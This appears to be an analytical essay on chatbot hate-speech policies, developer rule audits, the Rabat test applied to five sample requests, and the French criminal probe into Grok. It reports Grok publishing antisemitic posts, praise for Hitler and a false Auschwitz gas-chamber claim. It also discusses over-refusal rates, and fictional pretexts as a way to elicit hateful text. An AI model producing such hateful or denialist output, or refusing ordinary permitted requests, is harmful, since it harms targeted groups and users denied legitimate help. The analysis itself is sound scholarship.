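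OpenAI restricts its models partly out of self-interest. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* listed among its goals preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". Preventing harm to others can fit Article 19, which allows restrictions that protect the rights or reputations *of others*. A government could not use the article to protect itself from embarrassment. A company has more freedom to protect its own reputation, but under Kaye's approach it should admit when a rule protects the company rather than the targets of hateful texts.

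Anthropic's usage policy was more detailed than most in mid-2025, when Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the rules of eight developers. It prohibited users from promoting "hateful behavior," violence or intimidation, and from depicting support for people or organizations associated with hateful behavior. It also prohibited promoting discriminatory practices based on "protected attributes." The examples it gave were religion, race, nationality, ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender, and it left the list open by adding "any other identifying trait."

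Read strictly, that last prohibition could rule out the post in request 2, because treating immigrants differently based on their religion is a discriminatory practice in the ordinary sense. But Geert Wilders made a similar proposal, and the Dutch court that acquitted him treated immigration as a subject on which politicians need wide freedom. If Anthropic applied its policy strictly, it would restrict political speech that some courts protect.

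Google's policy was shorter. It prohibited "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities" and specifically mentioned hate speech, but it did not specify which groups the rule protected. Google also reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighed the harm. These exceptions would probably cover the Nazi official's speech in request 5, although the playwright could not be sure in advance.

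Mistral AI, a French company, prohibited content promoting hate or discrimination based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, went much further and banned content that was "hateful," "offensive" or "vulgar." That wording covers most insults and plenty of ordinary comedy, and a law written like it would fail the legality condition.

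xAI, which makes Grok, had no rule on hate speech at all. Its terms of service warned users that, if they chose certain features or used suggestive or coarse language, Grok might reply with coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations or violence. The company thus presented offensive output mainly as something a user might choose. This makes sense for a user who wants rude jokes about themselves, but the members of an ethnic group do not choose the jokes that other people request about them.

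Some companies have also made general commitments to human rights. Google has promised to respect the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and uphold the UN Guiding Principles, and Meta adopted a corporate human rights policy in 2021. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration, including its protection of free expression, when it wrote Claude's 2023 constitution. In January 2026, it replaced that list of principles with a constitution that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. The 2025 audit had cited the 2023 constitution as evidence of Anthropic's commitment to human rights law, but Anthropic no longer uses that version in training.

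### Two audits of the rules

The Future of Free Speech, which openly advocates for free expression, has twice compared developers' policies with the Covenant. It recognizes that nobody has settled how human rights law should apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

For the first audit, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected the terms of service and usage policies of six chatbots on January 8, 2024: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AI21 Labs' chat, Cohere's Coral and Inflection's Pi. They used Kaye's four questions to test whether the policies were clear enough, and answered "No" to every question for all six chatbots. Inflection, for example, mentioned "slurs or dehumanizing language," but they considered even this too broad.

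The 2025 audit covered eight developers and again used Kaye's questions. It also checked whether each company stated an aim that Article 19 recognizes and whether it had publicly taken Aswad's three steps. No company with a hate speech policy received credit for explaining the harm behind the policy, exempting certain users or stating a legitimate aim. The table shows the other results and each company's score for its terms and policies in the group's wider ranking of support for free speech. That score also reflects rules on subjects other than hate speech.

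| Developer | Defines protected groups | Describes the type of hate | Takes Aswad's three steps | Score for terms and policies (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 11 |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 3 |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
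| Alibaba | No | No | No | 2 |

The results suggest some progress since 2024, but part of the coding was also more lenient. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues say they applied a "generous interpretation" to the question about types of hate and accepted policies that gave at least some detail. They also credited Mistral with defining protected groups because its usage policy had a closed list, even though the list in its terms of service ended in "etc." By contrast, they gave Google no credit for its exceptions for education and art because the wording was too vague, though a playwright might find those exceptions more useful than a precise list of protected groups.

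The audit's ratings were most generous on necessity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received a "Yes" on all three of Aswad's steps, mainly because their technical documents or public statements described efforts to reduce refusals or answer sensitive questions more fully. Meta, for instance, reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier model. Those figures measure how often the model refuses, but they don't show that the remaining refusals prevent any harm. It is also hard to see how a company could choose the least intrusive way to achieve an aim that, according to the same audit, it never stated.

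The "No" for legitimate aims is accurate, but it is a less serious criticism than it looks, because a rule against text that attacks ethnic groups obviously aims to protect the rights of the people in those groups. According to the audit, companies may have legitimate aims they did not write down, but a written aim would help users understand the limits of a rule. If Google said that its rule existed to prevent discrimination, a user could argue that a historian's quotation from a racist pamphlet did not threaten that aim.

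xAI's result shows how much the ranking depends on the group's priorities. The company had no hate speech policy to assess, and it received the highest score for terms and policies. This is reasonable if the purpose is to measure how few restrictions users face. But Kaye criticized companies whose definitions of hate speech were "non-existent," and he asked every company to say how it treats incitement under Article 20(2). By that standard, xAI should have received a "No" on his third question, since a user who read its terms could not tell whether the company allowed Grok to write the leaflet in request 4.

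### Open and closed lists of protected groups

In 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama objected to long lists of protected characteristics as well as open-ended ones. They checked whether companies limited their rules to hatred based on nationality, race, ethnicity or religion, the grounds in Article 20(2) of the Covenant and Article 4 of the convention against racial discrimination. Anthropic's list added gender and sexual orientation. Cohere's also included gender identity, disability, disease and age. Both lists were open-ended, and neither company explained why it had gone beyond the treaties.

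The auditors were right to ask for an explanation, since Kaye had asked for one too. But the treaties' short lists are a poor measure of how many groups a company should protect. States may prohibit incitement on other grounds, and Kaye's advice to protect groups as broadly as possible supports including women, gay people and people with disabilities. A developer that covered only the grounds in Article 20(2) could permit a leaflet urging violence against disabled people while prohibiting the same leaflet about a religious minority.

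Open-ended wording is harder to judge. The auditors object that users cannot predict what a phrase like "any other identifying trait" covers. Read literally, it could include landlords, billionaires or supporters of a football club, so a user might wonder whether Claude would refuse to write harsh satire about any of them. Anthropic's reference to "protected attributes" suggests a narrower meaning, but the company did not say who decides which attributes deserve protection.

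However, a closed list can leave out people who need protection. Anthropic's list did not mention disability, so only its open-ended phrase covered disabled people. Mistral's closed list included disability but not age or illness, so it would not clearly cover a text that stirred up hatred of people with HIV. The Covenant itself uses open wording when it forbids states to discriminate. Article 2 lists race, sex, religion and several other grounds, then adds "other status."

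The Covenant's example does not fully justify an open list in a rule that restricts speech. A court that interprets a non-discrimination clause broadly places more limits on the state, whereas a broad interpretation of a developer's hate speech rule places more limits on its users. This is why a criminal law needs a fairly precise list, especially if breaking it can lead to prison. A chatbot's refusal has much milder consequences, so a developer can reasonably accept some uncertainty to protect groups its lawyers did not think of.

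An open list is therefore a defect mainly when the company gives no principle for extending it. A developer could name the groups it already protects and say it will add others who face hatred or discrimination because of a similar characteristic. It could also publish examples, such as protecting refugees but not billionaires, and explain the difference. Users would still disagree about some cases, but they would know which principle the developer was applying.

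## Applying the six Rabat factors to requests made to a chatbot

Even when a rule against hateful content is well written, a model still has to decide whether a particular leaflet or joke breaks it. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012) offers the most detailed guidance in human rights law for such decisions, a six-factor test. A judge applying this test can hear evidence about who listened to a speech and what they did next, but a model has to respond within seconds, when the text does not yet exist and its eventual use is unknown.

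### Three questions about one text

People who argue about chatbots often confuse three questions: whether a state may punish a text, whether a developer must prevent its model from writing it, and whether a developer may decline to write it. For example, the fact that a joke is legal answers only the first question, so it doesn't show that a chatbot had no right to refuse to write it. Similarly, if every leading chatbot refuses to write a joke, that shows only what their developers have chosen, not that the joke is unlawful.

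The Rabat experts designed their test to decide when speech should be punished. Since advocacy means promoting hatred publicly, a text that never leaves the chat window is not incitement under Article 20(2), however vicious it is. A state might still punish someone for drafting a leaflet they plan to distribute, but it would have to justify a law against this under the three-part test and have evidence of the plan.

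Whether a developer must prevent a text depends mostly on national law, because the Covenant places no duty on companies. A law requiring chatbots to refuse certain requests would itself restrict expression, so it would also have to pass the three-part test. The United Nations committee's General Comment 34 applies that test to restrictions on electronic systems for spreading information, including search engines, and says that such restrictions should generally target specific content. A government could probably require chatbots to refuse to write leaflets that call for ethnic violence, but it could not require them to avoid all discussion of a religion. Where no such law exists, the developer has only its responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles to avoid contributing to harm.

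The developer is usually free to decline a request, though under Kaye's approach it should be able to explain why. The six factors can't oblige it to write anything. If a text does not meet the criteria, a court should not convict its author of criminal incitement, but a company may still have a good reason not to produce it.

### The factors before the text exists

A court assessing **context** can find out what was happening in a town when a leaflet appeared. A model has the conversation, what it learned in training and perhaps a search tool. It might find a news report about a riot, but probably not a rumor that spread through one neighborhood yesterday. The UN refugee agency's *Hate speech severity assessment*, a scale derived from the Rabat test, warns that assessors need a deep understanding of the local language, culture and politics. Speech that carries little risk in a country with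 strong democratic institutions may be dangerous elsewhere.

A developer could compensate by tightening its rules for a country during a crisis. Google announced a similar measure in December 2023, according to Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, when it said it would limit the election questions its chatbot answered before the 2024 American vote. Such limits are crude because they also affect voters with ordinary questions, at the time when people most need political information. A model that applied crisis rules to every country where tensions were high would restrict ordinary questions about immigration and religion in the same way.

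When a model writes the words, the **speaker** is not obvious. The model has no rights as a speaker. OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which the UN Special Rapporteur and three regional counterparts adopted in October 2025, affirms that human rights "cannot be claimed by artificial intelligence." According to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people still disagree about whether text written with AI's help deserves the same protection as other human expression. The note suggests criteria that include whether a person directed the expression or an agent produced it alone, and how closely the output follows what the user meant. By those criteria, a politician who dictates the main points of a speech and edits the draft is clearly its speaker, while someone who types one line and receives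 a long manifesto has a weaker claim to be the speaker.

The Rabat test considers the speaker mainly for their standing with the audience. If users publish a text under their own names, their standing counts, but a model cannot check whether the person typing is a mayor or a teenager. If a chatbot posts from its own account, the account's following counts, and the company that runs it is the closest thing to a speaker. In a private conversation, the user is the audience, so the chatbot's standing depends on how much the user trusts it.

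**Intent** is even harder to apply to a chatbot. A model has no intent in the legal sense, and its developer rarely intends incitement. If poor training leads a model to write an inflammatory leaflet, the developer has been negligent or perhaps reckless, and neither is sufficient under the Rabat test. That leaves the user's intent, which the model has to infer from the conversation.

An earlier message about frightening a particular family would be strong evidence of intent, but a model usually has much less. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about their intentions, though their explanations can still make a harmless or malicious purpose more likely. It suggests imagining 1,000 users who send the same message and finding the best response to all of them, because a model's replies are more like policies than individual choices.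 Most people who ask for a Nazi official's speech for a play are probably writers, students or teachers, while few who ask for a leaflet to drive their neighbors out before Friday are likely to have an innocent purpose.

A criminal court could not reason this way, because it has to find that the defendant meant harm, not just that most people who distribute such leaflets do. Anthropic also considers some tasks so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. That threshold for refusing is far lower than the Rabat Plan's threshold for punishing. Reasoning about groups of users is acceptable for a refusal because the consequences are milder. A playwright who is mistakenly refused can respond by describing the play, but a mistaken conviction could mean prison.

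A model has more information about **content and form** than about any other factor, since it writes the text. It can also leave out a sentence that would turn a complaint into a threat, whereas a judge has to assess a disputed passage as it stands.

Researchers have tried to break this factor into features that an automatic check could find. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) contains a template based mainly on Susan Benesch's work on dangerous speech, with Article 20(2) as a related source. A text fits if it demands or predicts a particular harm to a particular group, such as the loss of voting, property or civil rights. The leaflet in request 4 fits, but a demeaning joke usually doesn't, because it doesn't demand or predict harm.

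The template is less reliable for political proposals. Its examples of hateful text include a demand to deport all followers of a religion and a call for parliament to segregate a minority. Geert Wilders's call to end Muslim immigration had much the same structure, and a Dutch court acquitted him. The template also can't distinguish an author from a character, so it would flag the Nazi official's speech in the play if it called for violence. Such a check can identify texts that deserve a closer look, but it provides no evidence about who will distribute them or why.

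The **extent** of a text depends on the product. A reply in a private chat reaches one person. A chatbot that posts its replies automatically may reach thousands, and so may an agent (a model that can carry out tasks such as sending messages) that writes a thousand versions and sends each to a different reader. A request for 500 versions of a leaflet is evidence of extent. A developer knows whether its product publishes anything, so it can usually give its model good information about extent.

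In an ordinary chat, the **likelihood** of harm depends on whether the user later distributes the text and whether a reader acts on it. Anthropic generally treats harm that occurs through someone else's free choice as less serious than harm Claude causes directly. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. But these decisions can follow each other quickly. A user could print the leaflet on Thursday night and hand it out at the march the next morning.

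Anthropic also considers whether the user could get the same help elsewhere. The Rabat test rightly leaves this out, because a man who incites a crowd can't defend himself by saying that somebody else would have done it. Whether help is available elsewhere matters more to a developer that wants to know if a refusal does any good. Most people can write a crude leaflet themselves, so refusing to write one prevents less harm than refusing to translate it into six languages or adapt it for every street in a town.

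### Should the limits apply to writing or to publishing?

In 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama used extent and likelihood to argue that chatbots need fewer limits on hate speech than social media. Social media platforms show people posts they did not ask for, while a chatbot generally gives hateful text only to someone who requests it. The text is therefore less likely to spread widely or cause harm, and the other four factors do not obviously change. They concluded that most limits, if the law requires any, belong in "systems enabling publication" and not in a model's answers. They assumed that developers train their models well enough to keep hateful text away from people who did not request it.

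In their summary, they are more cautious than in the argument, describing only the extent of dissemination as less worrying. This is sensible because a private reply has an audience of one whoever asks for it, but the likelihood of harm depends on what that person plans to do with it.

The argument is still good for an ordinary chatbot. A platform can examine the finished post, the account that published it, the size of its audience and the replies, which gives it evidence on nearly all six factors. A chatbot that refuses a request has less evidence, and it also turns away users who would never have published anything, such as a student who wants to understand an opponent's case.

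Their own test complicates the argument, however, because 18 of the 28 prompts they gave each chatbot asked for Facebook posts, which are meant for publication. They could reply that Facebook would apply its own rules to those posts, but no platform reviews a printed leaflet or a speech at a march. For the leaflet in request 4, the chatbot's developer may be the last company with a chance to refuse. The argument is therefore more convincing for text that will pass through a moderated platform than for text that users will print or read aloud.

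It does not cover a bot that publishes its own replies, as Grok does on X. When Grok produced what Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) calls an "antisemitic tirade," people who had never asked it for anything could read the posts. A bot like this is a system that enables publication, so by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's reasoning it needs limits. A post affects its other readers the same way whether or not a user requested it.

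Agents that publish are a more mixed case. An agent with access to a user's accounts may write a post, choose the audience and publish it before the user has read it. The developer can separate these steps, for example by letting the agent draft a harsh political post but requiring the user to approve it before publication. The situation is then close to an ordinary chat, and the 2024 argument mostly holds. If the agent publishes without the user's approval, the developer's product is publishing the text, and the developer should not leave all the checking to the platforms.

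Bulk production is also a good objection. The Council of Europe warns that people can use generative AI to produce harmful content on a large scale and tailor it to particular social groups. A platform might receive 5,000 such posts from different accounts without recognizing that they belong to one campaign, while the AI developer can see that a single customer ordered them all. Volume alone proves little, because a candidate for office may have a good reason to want 5,000 versions of a letter. But high volume justifies stricter limits on marketing tools and on the direct access developers sell to other businesses when the text also stirs up hostility toward a group. In an ordinary chat, volume matters only when a user starts asking for text in similar quantities.

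The 2024 argument also treats the person who requests hateful text as someone who might spread it, although the text may persuade that person too. The Council of Europe describes how chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce their prejudices, and how memory features let a product tailor its replies using stored information about a user. In the OSCE declaration, free-expression experts add that personalized, interactive persuasion can radicalize people. If someone complains about a minority to a companion chatbot every night and it always agrees, they might come to hate that minority without anyone publishing anything.

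Article 20(2) does not fit this situation well, since there is no public advocacy and probably nobody who intends to incite. But the developer is responsible for what its product does to users, so the objection succeeds for companion chatbots and other products that build a long relationship with a user. It doesn't justify refusing to list the arguments in request 1, because that user asked for them and can judge them. A better safeguard is to train the chatbot not to volunteer hostility. Anthropic generally holds what Claude does without instructions to a higher standard than what it does at a user's explicit request.

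The mandate holders consider non-consensual manipulation an intrusion on the absolute right to form opinions. A chatbot would raise this concern whether it secretly steered users toward hatred or away from lawful views about immigration.

### The five sample requests

The table assumes an ordinary private chatbot and no information beyond the request. Its fifth column shows which way human rights law points, though the developer has no treaty duty to follow it.

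| Request | Article 20(2) | Six factors | Could a state restrict the text under the three-part test? | Result for the chatbot | Missing fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Arguments for excluding transgender women from women's sport | Does not apply | Informative content, no sign of intent to incite | Almost certainly not | Against refusal | The user plans to harass a particular athlete |
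| 2. Post calling for an end to immigration from countries of one religion | Applies only if the post advocates hatred and amounts to incitement | Political content and a public audience; likelihood depends on the place | Only if the wording or situation creates a specific threat | Against refusal, but less clearly | Attacks on believers are already under way |
| 3. Demeaning ethnic joke for a private chat | Probably does not apply | Small audience, low likelihood, unclear intent | Perhaps, but a penalty would be hard to justify | Open | Who is in the chat |
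| 4. Leaflet urging neighbors to drive out an ethnic group | Probably applies once someone distributes it | Direct call, near date and apparent intent; context and speaker unknown | Yes, and the state must prohibit it if it is incitement | For refusal | The leaflet is a prop for a film |
| 5. Nazi official's speech for a play | Does not apply if the play does not promote hatred | Hateful content, artistic purpose | Rarely | Against refusal | The play does not exist |

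**The arguments about sport** would fall outside Article 20(2) even if it covered gender identity, because a list of arguments does not advocate hatred. Article 19 protects the user's right to seek and receive them. In a 2023 American survey that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite, 69 percent of respondents thought transgender athletes should compete only on teams that match their birth gender. The Covenant would protect the request however few people agreed, but the figure shows how much ordinary debate a refusal would exclude. Anthropic's policy also favors an answer, since the company wants Claude to "provide the best case for most viewpoints" when users ask for it. The result would change if the user had spent the previous ten messages looking for a school athlete's address.

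**The immigration post** comes closer to prohibited incitement. It calls for a government to treat people differently because of the main religion in their country, and Article 20(2) mentions incitement to discrimination. But the article also requires advocacy of hatred, and a person can want less immigration without hating immigrants. Wilders's acquittal supports this reading, though not conclusively, because the UN Human Rights Committee never decided whether his statements were incitement.

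The law therefore weighs against refusing a post that argues for the policy. It gives much less support to a post that presents all the followers of the religion as criminals. The user's request could produce either one, and the model controls which it writes, but the danger also depends on circumstances outside its control. If crowds were attacking mosques that week and the user was a politician with a large following, even a restrained post might add to the danger. A court would then have to weigh that danger against the high value the Covenant places on political debate, and a developer could reasonably decide that the model should not write the post until the violence had ended.

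Human rights law does not settle whether a model should write **the ethnic joke**. A state would struggle to justify fining someone for sharing it with a few friends, and nothing in the Covenant requires a company to write it. Who is in the chat could matter more than how the joke is worded. The joke could be part of harassment at work if the chat includes a colleague from the ethnic group, but it may not demean anyone if everyone in the chat belongs to the group and regularly makes fun of it. A user could tell the model who is in the chat, but the model could not check. A developer has to decide how much contempt its product should help people express when it cannot identify a particular victim, and the six factors were not meant for that decision.

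**The leaflet** is the clearest case for refusal. The request contains a target group, a call for action, a date and a plan to distribute the text. It doesn't show whether the area is tense or whether the user has any influence there, so the chatbot could not confirm all six criteria for a criminal offense. It can refuse without confirming them because refusing doesn't convict the user of a crime. Wrongly complying may also force a family to leave its home, which is worse than leaving a user to write a leaflet without help.

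Even here, the developer's reason to refuse is its responsibility under the Guiding Principles, not the state's duty to prohibit incitement. A screenwriter who needed the leaflet as a prop could get a different result by describing the scene, but the chatbot would still have reason to leave out a real town and date.

**The speech for a play** is hateful because the character who gives it is a Nazi, but the playwright does not advocate hatred by putting it on stage. The OHCHR test expressly includes works of art under the extent factor, so plays are not exempt, but a court would have to read the speech together with the rest of the play. Under the OSCE declaration, states should also ensure that their responses to AI do not suppress satire or other legitimate expression.

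The main risk is that the user has invented the play. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes use creative work as a pretext for harmful requests, and it treats a user who gives false context as at least partly responsible for any resulting harm. The conversation may reveal the deception, for example if the user asks the chatbot to remove the character's name, replace the historical victims with a local minority and add the time of tomorrow's rally. The speech would then be much like the leaflet, and the model should respond to the new text even if the user still calls it a play.

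### Responses short of refusal

A chatbot can respond in ways that fall between writing exactly what the user wants and refusing. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) contrasts the Rabat Plan's graded responses with treating every case as criminal. Those graded responses suit a chatbot as well as a court, and so does Aswad's advice to choose the least intrusive tool.

For the arguments about sport, the chatbot can attribute each argument to the people who make it, point out where they disagree with others about the evidence, and add the main objections. But it should still supply the arguments, because a chatbot that gives one sentence of argument and five paragraphs of warnings has refused most of the request.

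For the immigration post, the chatbot can argue for the policy and leave out generalizations about believers, but it should tell the user that it left them out. If it softens the text without saying so, the user can't object to the change or understand which rule led to it. Anthropic allows Claude to write a persuasive essay it disagrees with, since both Claude and the user know the essay doesn't express Claude's own views, and Claude can add a caveat saying so. But a caveat in the chat does little for the public, because the user can leave it out of the post.

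A fictional frame can do more, because the chatbot can write the play's speech as part of a scene, with stage directions, interruptions and references to the period. These details make the speech more useful to a playwright and less convenient for someone who wants one for a rally, although anyone can delete the stage directions. The chatbot also shouldn't make the official sound reasonable just to avoid offensive lines, because that would give the audience a more flattering picture of Nazism than the playwright intended.

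Toning down a call to drive out an ethnic group would not make it acceptable. But the user may have a real complaint about crime or housing, and the chatbot can offer to draft a letter to the local council about it without blaming the group. It can do this without accusing the user of planning violence, although this request gives it some reason for suspicion.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama suggest giving users more control over the kinds of content they see. A setting for offensive humor could keep people who dislike such jokes from receiving them by accident, but it would not protect the ethnic group the joke targets. They also suggest that developers might give certain users more access, for instance for investigations. A researcher who studies racist jokes could then obtain examples that the ordinary chatbot refuses to write. The developer would first have to verify the researcher's identity,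 and some people who study extremist groups have good reasons not to give a company their names.

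## Grok's Holocaust-denial posts and the French criminal case

Investigating judges in Paris now have a case about hateful text in the chatbot Grok's public replies on X, the social network that Elon Musk's company xAI bought in March 2025. No employee checks these replies before they appear.

### The posts of July and November 2025

In July 2025, Grok published a series of antisemitic posts. According to LDH and SOS Racisme's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), a joint statement by two French rights groups, one user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best at dealing with supposed hatred of white people, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. xAI apologized a few days later and blamed an update, active for about sixteen hours, that had made Grok likely to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The update included an instruction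 not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Employees wrote that instruction and so helped cause the posts, although they did not write the posts themselves.

That November, Grok answered a user in French with the false claim that the Nazis had designed the Auschwitz gas chambers for disinfection, not mass murder. It added arguments about ventilation and chemical traces that Holocaust deniers have used for decades. Two days later, the post was still online and had about a million views, according to the AFP news agency report *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*.

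French ministers called the content "manifestly illicit," referred it to the police platform for illegal online material and alerted the country's digital regulator, as the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported. LDH and SOS Racisme announced a criminal complaint. They argued that such a post was predictable because X's algorithms favored hateful content and the company did little to moderate it.

*Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, by Davies, reports that Grok later posted that its answer had been wrong and cited evidence that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B to kill more than a million people at Auschwitz. The Independent found that Grok's later answers about the camp appeared accurate. These corrections don't show what had gone wrong, since a model can answer the same question differently on another day. They also wouldn't undo an offense, because the crime is complete once someone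 publishes the denial. X and xAI did not immediately respond to journalists' questions about the posts.

### The investigation of X

Paris prosecutors were already investigating X. On January 12, 2025, a member of parliament and a senior official had reported that someone might be using X's algorithm for foreign interference, according to the prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025). In November, the prosecutors added Grok's Holocaust-denial posts to that investigation and told AFP that they would analyze how the AI worked.

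On February 3, 2026, investigators searched X's French offices. The Parquet de Paris (2026) also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on April 20, and called employees as witnesses. It said it was taking a constructive approach and wanted X to comply with French law. X denied wrongdoing. The company called the search "law enforcement theater," as DW reported, and Musk called it a "political attack."

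Musk and Yaccarino did not attend the interviews. The US Justice Department had told French authorities that it would not facilitate their investigation, according to Newswav's *Elon Musk summoned to Paris over X child abuse and deepfake allegations*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. This refusal could matter a great deal for the denial charge, because the records of how xAI trained and instructed Grok are probably in the United States.

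On May 7, the Parquet de Paris (2026) announced a judicial investigation, which puts independent judges in charge. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp, under formal investigation. If the people summoned fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation requires serious or consistent evidence that a person took part in an offense, but it is not a conviction and may not lead to a trial. The case also covers sexual images, data extraction and other matters.

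The judges do not appear to have announced a decision on the request. In late August, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling for Musk's formal investigation in a forthcoming book. A prosecutor's book about an open case makes X's claim that the case is political easier to argue, but doesn't prove it.

### Which offense, and whose?

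In their February and May 2026 statements, the prosecutors listed the denial of a crime against humanity as a separate offense and used "complicity" only for images of child abuse. The May statement describes the denial as "facilitated by" Grok. News reports, however, have often described the suspected offense as *complicity* in denying crimes against humanity.

The difference matters because French law defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps or encourages another person to commit a crime. Users who shared illegal images could be the main offenders, with X's managers as their accomplices. But no person wrote the sentences about Auschwitz, and Grok can't commit a crime. If the managers were only accomplices to the denial, prosecutors would still have to find a main offender.

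French press law offers a way around this problem by assigning responsibility in a fixed order, often called a "cascade." A newspaper's publication director is the main offender even if somebody else wrote the article, and the writer is the accomplice. If there is no director to prosecute, responsibility passes to the writer and then to others, such as the printer. A court can therefore convict someone over an anonymous article without knowing who wrote it.

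Online, the director is the main offender only if the service recorded the message in some form before making it public. Otherwise, the main offender is the author or, failing that, the "producer," roughly the person who set up the service. Grok's answer exists briefly before it appears on X, but nobody has a chance to read it. A court would have to decide whether that counts as recording the message beforehand.

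Several people might count as the author:

- **The user** asked the question. That alone doesn't make someone the author of the answer, though a user who deliberately led Grok to publish a denial would have a much weaker defense.
- **xAI's engineers** trained the model and wrote its instructions. There is no public evidence that any of them wanted it to deny the Holocaust, or that an instruction like the one in July caused the November post.
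- **The managers** decided to let a program publish text that nobody had read. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino as the people who managed X in fact and in law.

The managers are the most plausible people to hold responsible, just as an editor who chooses to print letters unread is responsible for that choice. The comparison is imperfect because an editor could read the letters, while nobody could read all of Grok's answers without ending the service in its present form. The case against Yaccarino is especially unclear, since she left X in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz post. The prosecutors have not said publicly which suspect they connect with which offense.

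Intent is another difficulty, because French law normally requires it for an offense this serious. The rights groups' argument that the post was predictable, especially after July, would show only carelessness. If the judges treat a manager as the publication director, the case becomes easier to prove, because press law holds directors responsible for failing to check what they publish. Otherwise, prosecutors may need evidence that someone knew about the post and left it up.

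French law currently excludes companies from criminal liability for most press offenses, including Holocaust denial. In July 2026 the government proposed a bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (2026), that would let courts convict a company of denial if one of its governing bodies or representatives committed the offense on its behalf. A conviction would therefore still require a responsible human. According to the bill's impact study, the change would apply to cases already under way. But Article 15 of the Covenant forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime at the time, so the new rule should not apply to a post from November 2025. The companies could still face charges over the other offenses.

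X might also argue that it only hosts what others post. European law generally protects a host from liability for users' illegal content until the host learns of it. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, August 2026) described unconfirmed reports that magistrates were considering whether to treat X as a co-author of its users' offenses instead of a host. That would be a drastic change, but prosecutors don't need it for Grok, because a product of X's own corporate group wrote the answer to the user's question.

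### The posts under the Covenant

A post like this is an offense under France's Gayssot Act even if it stirs up no hatred. In the United States, the First Amendment would protect it if a person had written it, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the companion service Character.AI counts as speech.

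The UN Human Rights Committee accepted Faurisson's conviction for a very similar claim but later rejected memory laws. The most detailed separate opinion in *Faurisson* relied on what he had implied about Jews. The passage the French groups quote from Grok does not mention Jews, and there was no speaker whose purpose a court could examine.

This makes a conviction harder to justify than Faurisson's. The French courts would have to rely on the post's likely effect, and its million views don't show whether it persuaded anyone. The courts could still reason that readers might trust a chatbot's technical explanation more than a known denier's, and that antisemites could share the post as independent confirmation. Those concerns are reasonable, but they may not establish the direct connection to a threat that General Comment 34 requires.

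Grok has no right to free expression, so it is also unclear whose right a conviction would restrict. Musk could defend the post as his own expression, but he would then be accepting that he was its author. If he denied any involvement, his strongest defense would be lack of intent rather than freedom of speech.

Users have a stronger claim under Article 19. If a manager could go to prison over any false sentence a chatbot writes about Auschwitz, a cautious company might make the chatbot refuse all questions about the camp. A student who asked why deniers' arguments about ventilation are wrong would then get no answer. This is a reason to punish knowing failures rather than every error.

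The three-part test raises two more problems for the prosecution. On legality, the managers of a chatbot company could not easily tell from a press law of 1881, even as amended, whether they count as authors when the chatbot produces text. On necessity, French authorities could first order X to remove the post, or the European Commission could fine the company under EU law if it failed to control the risks. The prosecutor's stated aim of making X comply suggests that such measures might be enough.

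But they might not be. The post stayed online for at least two days and came only four months after xAI apologized for the July posts. A conviction would be easiest to defend if the judges found that someone in charge knew about the denial and deliberately left it online, but nobody has publicly shown this.

### The reactions in Poland and Turkey

In July 2025, Grok posted praise for Hitler and vulgar insults to politicians, including Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that Poland would report the chatbot to the European Commission, and argued that freedom of speech belongs to people, not to AI. His argument doesn't settle what the public may read. The Covenant also gives governments much less room to suppress abuse of a prime minister than praise for Hitler.

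On July 9, a court in Ankara, Turkey, blocked access to some of Grok's posts after prosecutors complained of insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and to religious values. The prosecutors also opened an investigation. Turkish law allows up to four years in prison for insulting the president.

Some features of the block count in its favor under human rights law. It covered about fifty posts rather than the whole service, a court approved it, and the prosecutors cited public order, a legitimate aim under Article 19. Turkey could also have cited protecting the reputations of others. But under General Comment 34, heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, and insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. The complaint about religious values conflicts with the Committee's rejection of blasphemy laws. In *Vedat Şorli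 v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him of insulting the president on Facebook.

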